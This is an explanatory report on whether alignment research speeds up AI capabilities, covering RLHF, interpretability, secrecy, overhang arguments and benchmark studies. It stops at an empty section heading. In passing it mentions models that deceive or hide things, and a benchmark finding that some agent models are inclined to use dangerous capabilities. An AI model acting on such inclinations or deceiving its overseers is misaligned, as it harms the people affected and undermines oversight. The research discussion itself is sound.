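# Predictions that alignment research would speed up AI capabilities, and how they fared

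## What a capability leak is and how a warning can be checked

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Since at least 2018, people who work on AI safety have warned that some of this research also helps AI companies build stronger systems or earn more from the ones they have. A capability leak is an increase in what AI systems can do, or in the money and talent behind them, that comes from alignment research. Writers in the field also call this a capability externality, after the economic term for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a deal, such as factory smoke that reaches the neighbours.

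The warnings usually concern an alignment agenda, meaning a sustained line of alignment research. People have warned about six agendas: human feedback training, iterated amplification, interpretability, evaluations, automated alignment research and agent foundations. Many of the warnings are now old enough to compare with what happened. Checking them requires a little knowledge of how developers build a model and some agreement on what counts as a warning coming true.

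### How a model gets its abilities

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting the weights on many examples until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. A language model mostly practises guessing what comes next in a text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but is awkward to use for answering questions.

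The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on less material for a narrower purpose. In the simplest version, the developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. Instead, the model makes an attempt, the attempt gets a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result depends heavily on where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from people's judgements of which outputs they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs correctly.

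According to Bengio and colleagues, until about 2025 models improved largely because developers made them bigger and put more data and computing power into pre-training. Since then, more of the gains have come from the training that follows pre-training, and from letting a model work longer on a problem before it answers. Alignment researchers have always been interested in this later training because developers can use it to shape a model's behaviour. They now work on much the same part of the process as the people trying to make models more capable.

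### Alignment, capabilities and differential progress

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. It defines alignment as the system's propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk, draws a similar distinction in people, noting that a knowledgeable and quick-witted agent need not be honest or kind.

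The line between alignment and capabilities is harder to find in a working system. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program whose programmer intends it to win. A version that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what the programmer intended. A similar problem arises with truthfulness, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* splits into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Making a model more truthful by making it more accurate also makes it more capable. Work on calibration or honesty is more likely to leave general ability unchanged.

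The same guide proposes measuring general capabilities alongside safety. Suppose a researcher produces two improved versions of a model. One does better only on a safety test, while the other also does better on general tasks. Only the second carries a capability externality, and reporting both scores lets readers see it. The guide tries this on anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike those a model trained on. Across ordinary image-recognition models, detection scores rise with accuracy, but it is possible to improve detection without simply raising accuracy. The test is sensible but limited, because it only catches gains in the researcher's own model. It would miss the paper's effect on another laboratory that read it and built something stronger two years later.

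The measurement reflects an older aim called differential progress, which is to advance safety faster than capabilities. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that bans on profitable technologies would rarely hold, but that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines and sensors, for instance, come before new biological weapons. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended this to knowledge in general. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *Differential intellectual progress*, they wanted AI safety work to outpace capabilities work, so that safe superhuman AI comes before any other kind. The idea now appears in *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an online AI safety textbook, and a weaker form of it has reached governments. The Singapore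 AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a meeting held to drive investment in safety research so that the research "keeps pace" with capabilities.

The principle leaves open which technologies to promote and which to slow. In 2002 Bostrom included superintelligence among those worth promoting because he thought it would help against the other dangers. The principle also leaves open whether it is enough for safety to advance faster than capabilities. A project that adds ten units of safety and one of capability improves the balance between them but still increases capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends improving the balance, and advises more cautious researchers to avoid general capability gains altogether.

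### Six ways for a leak to happen

In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (April 2023), the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, could lead to stronger models. They wanted to help researchers decide what to publish, but the three ways apply to any research agenda.

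The most direct kind of capability leak is a finding that itself improves models. A small example is debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their claims. An OpenAI team proposed it in 2018 as a way to keep AI in line with human goals. *Alignment and capabilities* points out that debate also raised accuracy at classifying images in the team's experiment.

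A finding may also inspire capabilities work without improving anything on its own. Researchers at Anthropic had studied induction heads, components of a language model that pick up a pattern earlier in a text and continue it. In December 2022 another group published H3, a design meant to handle longer texts with less computation, and credited the Anthropic work as an inspiration. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) explains H3's technical appeal. In the usual design, computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the computation, whereas with H3 it slightly more than doubles.

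Some tools also speed up capabilities work. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that if a developer could reliably detect whether a network had learned a given concept, each round of fine-tuning would go faster, because the developer would see sooner what had worked. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues more broadly that developers who understand what they are building will build it faster.

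Three more routes complete the set, and they have less to do with scientific insight.

Companies can adopt an alignment method outright, as they did with RLHF. Alignment researchers developed RLHF to convey goals that are hard to write down as rules, and it is now an ordinary part of building a commercial model. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* explains that because people prefer smarter answers, a model that learns to please them across summarising, answering questions and writing code may become more capable in general.

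Alignment work can make a product easier to sell. Suppose a customer-service assistant sometimes insults customers. Researchers who fix this add no new skill, but the company can now charge for the assistant and spend the income on a larger model. That income matters a great deal because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

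Alignment research can also speed up capabilities by training people who later move to capabilities work. A student who learns to train language models in order to study how they deceive has most of the skills a company wants in someone hired to make them stronger. In the comments under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an academic at the University of Melbourne observed that the two kinds of work draw on largely the same people, and took this as a reason to recruit more of them into alignment. People move in both directions, so anyone counting those who left alignment for capabilities would also need to count those who moved the other way.

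Leaks of ideas are easier to find than leaks of money or people, regardless of how common each is. A borrowed idea often appears in a list of references. Extra revenue appears in a company's accounts, if anywhere, and the accounts don't show which research earned it. A change of job may be recorded only in a CV.

### Four questions to put to a warning

The same four questions apply to every agenda.

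1. Did somebody write the warning down before the outcome?
2. Did the predicted thing happen?
3. Did it happen through the agenda in the warning?
4. Would it have come about as soon anyway?

It can be hard to tell whether a warning came before the event it describes. Hobbhahn and Chan's list of routes appeared four months after H3. In H3's case, the idea that interpretability would inspire new designs described something that had already happened, though it could be mistaken for a forecast. One of the pair recalled, in a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that worry about H3 had prompted the discussion behind their post.

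Whether a warning came true depends on how strong its prediction was. "This research will help capabilities" is true if even one engineer finds one paper useful, while "This research will let a leading company train a better model" is much harder to fulfill. The wording has to stay fixed while one checks the outcome, or almost any warning will count as correct.

Showing that the agenda was the cause requires a chain of evidence from citations, developers' accounts of what they used, and the careers of the people who did the work. An acknowledgement in a paper is good evidence that its authors had the earlier work in mind, but weaker evidence that they needed it.

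The counterfactual effect of research is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. An outcome is overdetermined if other causes would have produced it anyway. Learning from human reactions, for example, was never exclusive to alignment research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* notes that search engines, advertising, recommendation and machine translation systems all use it. Nobody can rerun history without a given paper, but one can ask who else was working on the idea, how far behind they were, and whether they had their own reason to finish. The answer is usually a span of time, and a leak that brought a method forward by three years matters more than one that did so by three weeks.

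Each warning gets one of four verdicts. A warning *came true* if the predicted outcome happened through the agenda in question. It *came true but not through the agenda* if the outcome happened another way, as when a company reaches the feared method without help from alignment research. The verdict is *not seen* if the public record shows no sign of the outcome. The verdict is *cannot be told* if the warning was too vague to test or the deciding evidence is out of reach.

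This report gives the counterfactual answer alongside the verdict, because a leak can be real and still make little difference to the pace of AI. The exception is a warning that predicts faster progress in general rather than a particular event. In that case, if rivals would have made the same advance in the same month, progress did not speed up and the prediction did not come true.

Two of the verdicts are easy to overinterpret. A warning marked "not seen" may still come true, since few warnings have a deadline. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post expected the uses of an insight to become clear only years after publication. Hobbhahn and Chan add that a few findings probably account for most of the effect, so five harmless papers are little evidence that a sixth will be harmless. "Cannot be told" will come up often because companies keep their methods secret. Bengio and colleagues find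 that the public and policymakers know little about how developers make most of the advanced models, and least of all about models that companies use only internally.

### Why the date counts

A warning recalled after the event is weaker evidence than one in a text dated before it. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did, which psychologists call hindsight bias, and they can be sincere about it. Researchers are also more likely to retell the worries that came true than the ones that didn't, so their stories don't show how often such worries are right. The wording of a recalled warning also tends to shift to match what happened. For example, "this could be risky" becomes "this will make chatbots profitable" once chatbots are profitable. A dated text fixes the wording and keeps failed warnings on record alongside successful ones.

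Even a dated warning may not be a prediction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) briefly discusses possible harmful side effects for each of twenty-nine research directions. Critch and Krueger remark that including only directions free of such effects would have left "a very empty document". They also ask readers to treat the side effects as things that might happen and that researchers ought to avoid, not as a forecast. If one of these harms then appears, Critch and Krueger deserve credit for noticing the hazard. But they gave no odds, and they listed hazards for every direction, so at least one was very likely to occur. Someone who predicted what a single agenda would lead to took a larger risk of being wrong, so a correct prediction of that kind is better evidence of foresight.

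## The case for expecting leaks

People who warn about a particular alignment agenda often also believe that any alignment research good enough to matter will probably make AI systems more capable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued for this view at length, and others hold milder versions. Several arguments support it, some stronger than others.

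### More people work on capabilities

If somebody works out how a language model keeps track of a long conversation, an alignment researcher could use the finding to notice when a model is hiding something, and an engineer could use it to build a model that loses track less often. According to the asymmetry argument, the engineer will probably get more out of it. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and their problem is easier. They can quickly learn whether a change raised a test score, while alignment researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model's goals are safe.

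Publishing adds to the imbalance. Hobbhahn and Chan point out in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that most people in machine learning either want to improve capabilities or have careers that reward it, so a widely read paper mostly reaches them.

A commenter on their post drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, arguing that because so few people work on interpretability, a useful paper speeds up that field noticeably but barely changes the pace of the much larger capabilities field. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, makes a related argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expects safety research to cause only a small part of capabilities progress, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and each extra person adds less in a crowded field. If capabilities progress comes easily, a lot of it is happening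 anyway, so any leak is part of a larger total.

Christiano put figures on this in a comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post that urges alignment researchers not to speed AI up. He multiplies three numbers:

- *A* is the number of researchers working to prevent an AI catastrophe, as a share of all AI researchers. He puts it at 1% to 10%.
- *B* is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore leaks, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guesses 10%.
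- *C* is how many months of extra safety progress it takes to make up for capabilities arriving one month sooner. He uses 10.

The product, between 1% and 10%, is the harm from leaks as a share of the safety work's benefit. Christiano thinks the real disagreement is over *B*. People who expect leaks often seem to him to put it near 100%, or at ten times the effect of direct capabilities work for alignment work they consider good. The harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the benefit if *B* is 100%, and at least equals the benefit if *B* is ten times. All of these figures are guesses, but they show how much the estimate of harm depends on *B*, which neither side has measured.

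Another reply is that capabilities may be the easier problem because there are many ways to make a model stronger. One more way would then add little, since engineers would have found another. If alignment has few workable approaches, finding one would help much more. This reply works only if the finding is strong enough to help alignment at all. If alignment is so hard that most findings fall short, those findings may still help capabilities a little while doing nothing for alignment.

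Some people discussing Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought a researcher's aims matter too. They argued that many engineers are already trying to improve training and find it hard, so someone with a different goal is unlikely to do it by accident. Another participant answered that the physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't trying to make weapons either.

### Whether small leaks grow

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that small leaks do more damage than they seem to because progress compounds: better models attract money that pays for further improvements. The post illustrates this with two rising curves, one of which gets a small early lift and reaches a dangerous level much sooner.

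Commenters pointed out that the "small" lift in the drawing was roughly a doubling. They also argued that if progress is exponential, a leak brings later milestones forward only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain, and compounding doesn't increase that time. For example, if capabilities double every year and a leak raises them by 5%, the field would have made that gain in about 26 days, so every later milestone arrives about 26 days early. One commenter thought the post's claim might still hold if growth were faster than exponential.

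The post also warns that if every alignment researcher excuses a small leak, the leaks add up. That is true, but Christiano's estimate already covers the whole field.

### The most useful research may leak the most

A high value for *B* would make sense if alignment and capabilities needed the same knowledge. Hobbhahn and Chan think this is likely for interpretability. They expect a finding to help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much it helps alignment, because both depend on understanding the model. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* states the general claim: "Alignment bottlenecks are also capabilities bottlenecks".

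Lucius, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected in their post, thinks alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand. It would be an ordinary computer program that works about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. He argues that anyone who could do that could probably also design much better models, since engineers arrived at the current designs mostly by guesswork. A commenter on the post compares the situation to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors.

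If this is right, it is not very reassuring that an alignment agenda has never made a model more capable. The researchers pursuing it may not understand models well enough to improve them or to align them.

Stephen Casper, another researcher Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, notes, however, that many methods that make a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task. Examples include disentanglement, which pushes a network to keep different concepts apart, and adversarial training, which trains it on inputs designed to fool it. The anomaly detection results in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* are further counterevidence. So the link isn't a strict law, at least for the fairly modest methods researchers have now.

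The proportionality argument is testable, although it is easy to explain away any result by treating a leak as confirmation and the absence of one as a sign that the research was weak. If the argument is right, large leaks should appear when an agenda starts to deliver large safety benefits. If researchers could reliably catch deceptive models for several years, and nobody built a stronger model with the same methods, that would count heavily against the argument.

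### Capability gains may come first

Soares went further in 2023, arguing that alignment research will usually produce large capability gains before large safety gains. Training produces the inside of a modern model without anyone designing it, and Soares expects it to be a mess of coincidences and makeshift solutions. He argues that researchers would have to understand and untangle this mess to aim the model at the right goals. Untangling it would also make the model more capable, because a tangled system wastes effort and makes mistakes. Soares guesses that researchers will notice the waste before they learn how to correct the goals. Alignment would then always lag behind capabilities, because each step towards it would give somebody close to the work a way to build a stronger system. He expects this of both interpretability and AI research assistants.

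An earlier piece by Soares, *a note about differential technological development*, explains why he thinks the order matters so much. More people can speed up some work, but other work has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Soares believes that the alignment work limiting overall progress is sequential, and that there will be a few years at most to do it once an early form of human-level AI exists. He therefore rejects the argument that two units of alignment progress are worth one unit of capabilities progress. In his view, the two units usually come from work that a bigger team could have done faster, while the capabilities progress shortens the time left for sequential work, which hiring more people can't make up for.

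Christiano disputes Soares's claim that alignment work is sequential in a way that capabilities work isn't, and says Soares offers no real evidence for it. The argument about untangling also has a gap, because knowing that a model will behave well in new situations may take less detailed knowledge than rebuilding it to run better. Similarly, a bank can find out that a clerk is honest without learning how to make clerks faster.

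Soares would answer that the bank has only seen the clerk in ordinary conditions. He compares testing an AI to making someone mock dictator of a town to see how he would behave with a real army. The test can't show this, because the temptation is different. He thinks people could predict what an AI would do with real power only if they had a detailed theory of how it thinks. Much of the dispute is about whether safety requires that kind of theory. If it does, Soares's ordering is plausible. If researchers can establish good behaviour from broader properties of a model, they may get safety without learning how to make the model stronger.

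One could check the ordering by dating the first large gain of each kind, but the two sides would first have to agree on what counts. Soares regards training a chatbot not to say offensive things as superficial and doesn't count it as alignment, so an early safety gain of that sort wouldn't change his mind.

### A few findings matter most, and nobody can unpublish them

Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to matter most, on the scale of the original paper on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. That paper probably changed the whole field. Research on superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, could produce a similar case. Fully understanding it might make models far easier to interpret, and might also cut the computation a transformer needs by a factor of ten.

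A short clean record can therefore mislead. If one paper in a hundred caused a major leak, a sample of fifty would still contain none about 60% of the time. The benefits are just as uneven, as Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge, so uneven harms alone don't show that research does more harm than good, but they do suggest where to be careful. Hobbhahn and Chan consider it very low risk to publish one more example of a known kind of mechanism, and worry mostly about foundational insights.

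Published ideas are hard to take back, because readers will have saved copies and anyone who remembers an idea can rebuild it. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggest matching the audience to the risk, from a document for trusted colleagues to an alignment forum, a public preprint and finally a conference. Soares would like a large interpretability community that shares its results freely, but only among its members, and MIRI had already made secrecy the default for its own new research. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks such caution easily becomes paralysing. He considers indirect effects too hard to track, and says that research which would do direct harm if published is mostly not worth doing.

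It isn't clear how long secrecy delays progress. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. People around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a language model, knew the method a few years before it spread, and the post claims that this delay slowed progress drastically. A commenter replied that AI laboratories had already discussed the method many times and that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, which would mean the delay made almost no difference.

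The same commenter doubted that training models to reason this way added much. That doubt now looks mistaken, because companies train their leading models to reason at length and much recent progress comes from it. But such training may still have been of little use to the weaker models of a few years earlier.

### Critch and Krueger's list of side effects

In June 2020 Critch and Krueger applied the general worry to particular kinds of research. For most of their twenty-nine research directions, they start with an analogy from ordinary life, then describe a scenario in which the research helps to prevent human extinction, the other directions it would support, existing work to build on, and possible side effects. The analogy for preference learning is a chief executive who asks an employee to raise profits and trusts her not to hack a competitor's bank account. Critch and Krueger call their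 method "highly rudimentary".

On transparency, they warn that tools for understanding AI systems might let engineers build much more complex systems than they otherwise could. If the tools then failed on systems almost too powerful for people to stop, humanity would have reached those systems sooner with no way to check them. Researchers can already look for cases where engineers used such tools to build something they couldn't have built without them, though they may disagree about what counts as "much more complex". Nobody can test whether the tools fail on nearly unstoppable systems until such systems exist.

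Preference learning is the direction closest to RLHF. Critch and Krueger worry that a system or institution with precise knowledge of people's preferences could satisfy their short-term wishes, win their trust and then exploit it. This concern is separate from faster AI progress, and the commercial success of RLHF neither confirms nor refutes it. They did foresee commercial use, writing in their review of existing work that products such as personal assistant software "will surely become more prevalent over the coming decade". That forecast came true with ChatGPT in under three years, but they didn't list the spread of such products as a harm.

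Two other entries come closer to predicting a capability leak. One concerns bounded rationality, the study of how well a person or machine can reason with limited computing power. A good theory of it would let researchers skip experiments whose results they could already predict, and might inspire more efficient learning algorithms. Both effects would speed up AI and should be visible in papers that use the theory.

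The other entry is about inferring what people believe. Critch and Krueger warn that methods for doing this could be applied to written text and let a system absorb the knowledge of the whole internet. Language models have since absorbed much of that knowledge, but they did so by learning to predict text in pre-training, without any special method for inferring beliefs. OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3, a model trained largely on internet text, about two weeks before their warning, so this was already under way.

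## The case that leaks are small, inevitable or worth their price

People who worry less about capability leaks argue that the leaks are small, that the advances would have come anyway, or that the research does enough good to make up for the harm. Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF uses all three arguments within a few paragraphs, but each needs its own evidence. The arguments can also weaken one another. One benefit he claims is that progress now makes later progress less abrupt, but a leak that speeds up progress by only a few days can't smooth it out much.

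### Small leaks

As the previous section noted, Christiano estimated that the harm from leaks is 1% to 10% of the benefit of safety work. In the same comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he says he expects the true figure to be nearer 1%, because research is only part of what speeds AI up. He thinks better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also contribute, and he attributes less than 30% of the speedup to capabilities research. He has also guessed that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by perhaps 3%, partly because they would still need computing power, and that adding the same number of safety researchers would speed it up by less than 1%.

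Counting researchers can mislead if a few of them have unusual influence. In the 2010s, people worried about AI safety made up a large share of the small group who took human-level AI seriously, and some of them helped to build OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano agrees that this mattered, and thinks safety-minded people sped AI up mainly by training much larger models, above all GPT-3. But that was deliberate capabilities work, which he considers a much bigger issue than leaks from safety research. An estimate that includes both would be far higher than his.

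Another argument is that many alignment researchers favor ideas that are unlikely to scale. They would like networks with tidy, understandable parts, which means designing some of the structure by hand. Such designs often help small models but then lose to plainer ones that make better use of more computing power. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the "bitter lesson" of AI research. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise note that most past advances came from broad insights and trial and error, with little detailed understanding of networks. There are exceptions, such as the transformer, a hand-designed structure that scales very well. The argument also doesn't apply to RLHF, which adds no structure to the network and only gives training a new target.

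The argument from market efficiency is more general. Companies pay well for anything that makes a model stronger, so if an alignment researcher's idea would do that, capabilities researchers are probably pursuing it already. If they aren't, the idea probably doesn't work.

However, this argument depends on many other researchers looking for the same advances. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture points out that few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. The argument is therefore stronger against a warning made today than against one made in 2018. It also depends on those researchers pursuing the right approaches. Even Christiano, who thinks the argument is mostly right, believes the field persistently overvalued clever ideas and undervalued spending more on larger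 models.

Alignment researchers are especially likely to find ideas the market has missed, because they often work on problems they expect stronger models to have. A company that wants a better product this year has little reason to develop a method that current models are too weak to use. A safety researcher may develop it anyway and have it ready when models improve. A lack of commercial interest in such a method is therefore poor evidence that it has no commercial value. Christiano says his team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, though people still dispute how much ChatGPT owed to it.

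### Inevitable advances

Suppose somebody is certain to invent a method within two years. An alignment researcher who publishes it now changes only the date, but that can give companies up to two extra years to sell better products, raise money and build on the method, and leave everyone else less time to prepare for what those companies build.

Christiano always expected somebody to develop RLHF, but he thinks doing it sooner was useful because it let alignment researchers start sooner on the harder problems that come next. By the same reasoning, it let capabilities researchers start sooner on their next problems. A defender of the research who counts the earlier date as a benefit to safety also has to count the harm from speeding up capabilities.

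An early gain would matter less if progress slowed down afterwards. In a comment on Conjecture's post, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, described unpublished work on this question. The group compared two simple models of technological progress. In one, progress follows a trend that depends only on time, so a large advance now is little help in predicting when later ones will come. In the other, advances arrive at random and add up, so a large advance brings every later milestone closer. The group found that large advances in AI and other technologies seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, which fits the second model better. The data were limited and the researcher called the work "super preliminary", but it is some evidence that early gains last.

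Conjecture also questions how much was inevitable. It thinks AI could have taken other routes, such as systems built on symbols and rules, or small networks that each solve part of a problem, until GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scaling. Once companies have committed to large language models, somebody will probably find a given way to fine-tune them, but it is much less certain that companies would have committed to them at the same time without GPT-2 and GPT-3.

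### The overhang argument

A capability overhang is a gap between what people could do with existing AI technology and what they have done with it. Christiano argues that avoiding methods like RLHF creates such a gap. In his account, people underestimate AI for longer and progress is slower for a while, but it becomes faster and more abrupt when they realise their mistake.

He illustrates the trade-off with an advance that makes AI look as good today as it would otherwise have looked in a year. He thinks it is plausible that this brings dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because investment, chips and training people take time, and more impressive AI can speed them up only so much. The world then loses a year at today's level of AI and gains half a year at more advanced levels. If a later year is worth the same for safety as a year now, the net loss is equivalent to half a year. If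 it is worth twice as much, the two effects cancel out, and if it is worth three times as much, the advance does more good than harm.

Christiano thinks later years are worth considerably more than earlier ones, since governments and companies will take the risks more seriously and researchers will be able to study systems that are closer to being dangerous. But he doesn't conclude that faster progress is good. In 2023 he guessed that it had been helpful until about GPT-3, released in 2020, and probably harmful since. Conjecture replied that it largely agreed, but placed the turning point around GPT-2, a year earlier.

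*Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* applies similar reasoning to the past. If deep learning had taken off later and developed over a shorter period, safety organisations such as Redwood Research would have had less time to work.

The main weakness of the overhang argument is that closing one gap may open others. Conjecture sees no clear difference between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. One commenter on its post said closing a gap would obviously be good if somebody would almost certainly have closed it anyway and closing it early had no further effect on progress. That means a demonstration couldn't lead investors to spend more, and engineers couldn't learn anything extra from having the stronger system for longer. Real products rarely meet those conditions. Christiano's half-year and his value for later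 years are also guesses, and fairly small changes to either would reverse the answer.

The argument is more convincing for prompting tricks and fine-tuning methods than for chip factories. A company can add a trick or method to its models quickly, so holding one back mostly leads to a sudden jump later. Chip factories take years to build, so a delay in building them is harder to make up.

### What secrecy costs

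Researchers who keep their work private to prevent leaks also slow down alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan think alignment will probably take many people combining different approaches, which is hard if they can't read each other's work. Newcomers suffer most because they don't know the people who pass documents around privately, and publishing is their most obvious way to get noticed by an employer. Researchers also check their results more carefully when they expect strangers to read them.

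These drawbacks are serious for a field that is still small. Nanda, one of the researchers whose views Hobbhahn and Chan collected, wants interpretability to attract many academics, including some who are excited about capabilities. He accepts that this makes "do no harm" an unrealistic standard, and thinks that understanding superposition would be well worth the leaks. Christiano similarly argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that openness about what models can do helps society handle the risks.

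Avoiding risky topics can do even more damage than keeping results private. Christiano guesses that dropping 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as damaging as doing 30% less work on every topic, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

Most of these drawbacks come from making secrecy routine. A field that published nearly everything and held back one paper in a hundred would avoid most of them while still containing the worst leaks. But researchers would have to recognise the dangerous paper in advance, which Hobbhahn and Chan admit is often hard.

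### Measuring safety and capability separately

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, takes leaks seriously but thinks researchers can mostly avoid them. He co-wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which proposes reporting safety and general capability scores side by side. In principle a large safety gain could justify a small leak, but Hendrycks doesn't trust researchers to make that judgement, because capabilities work brings money and prestige. He would rather they aimed for no leaks.

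Some researchers say they need to advance capabilities to study the dangers of future systems. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* responds that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field will build stronger models anyway. Here the inevitability argument supports caution, because safety researchers don't have to do capabilities work that others will do.

Christiano thinks Hendrycks's rule would sacrifice realistic safety work for very small delays. Unreliable models hold back many products, so almost anything that makes models more reliable in practice also makes them more valuable. Hendrycks replies that commercial value and general capability are different. He is concerned with broad abilities such as reasoning and planning, which researchers can test. This focus makes his rule easier to apply, but it leaves out leaks through sales and investment.

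Applying the rule also requires tests that can distinguish safety from capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether existing safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) can do this. The title refers to passing off capability gains as safety progress. The team, which included Hendrycks, gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results into one capabilities score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score captured about 71% of that variation.

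The team then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capabilities score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they have no overall relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The team treated anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

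| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | TAP | −0.43 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
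| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capability. A developer can improve its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model. On some other benchmarks, more capable models did worse, so developers can't expect scaling to solve those problems.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration where lower is better, also improves with accuracy. A model that is 50% confident in every answer and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, but the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.09. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and calibration when they used the Brier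 score, but only 0.20 when they used a measure of calibration error alone.

These results are only indirect evidence about leaks, because they show that more capable models often get higher safety scores, not that safety research makes models more capable. Still, a researcher who raises a model's TruthfulQA score may have done so by improving the model in general, and readers can't tell from the score alone. Ren and colleagues make a stronger claim about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors. They argue that many of its methods are ordinary capability improvements, since researchers develop them on question-answering tests whose scores correlate closely with capability. Their suspicion is reasonable, but confirming it would require measuring how the methods themselves change a model.

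A later study, *PropensityBench* (2025), tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities when they work as agents, and finds that this inclination has little connection with general ability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, was among the most inclined to use dangerous capabilities, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet was also very capable but much less inclined. This fits a pattern Ren and colleagues had noticed in ethics tests, where more capable models knew more about right and wrong but did not behave better.

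Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that such correlations can depend heavily on how a test is scored and which models are included. In one of their tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges which were unsafe. Across 20 models, the score for correct answers on both safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. When the team counted only the safe records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so some of their figures might also change with a different selection.

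Safety is also difficult to treat as a single quantity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks and finds that tests of the same capability usually rank models similarly, while tests of the same safety concept often don't. The study doesn't attribute this to faulty tests, since a safety concept may cover several distinct things. So a researcher who improves one safety score and leaves capabilities unchanged may have made the model safer in only one narrow respect.

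Some researchers think trying to separate safety from capability in deep learning is misguided, because it can't be done and insisting on it would leave only work too narrow to matter. Hendrycks agrees that conceptual arguments can't separate the two but says measurements can, and he has challenged critics to name one major advance that came from interpretability. The benchmark results count against the strongest version of the objection, since several kinds of safety don't come with greater capability. Ren and colleagues also point to techniques that made models much harder to attack without necessarily making them more capable. Soares could accept all of this, because he expects the large leaks to come from work that reveals how a model thinks and what it is aiming for. Testing his view would require applying the same two measurements to such methods, once they work well enough to make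 a model safer.

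## Human feedback training: how much did it speed AI up?

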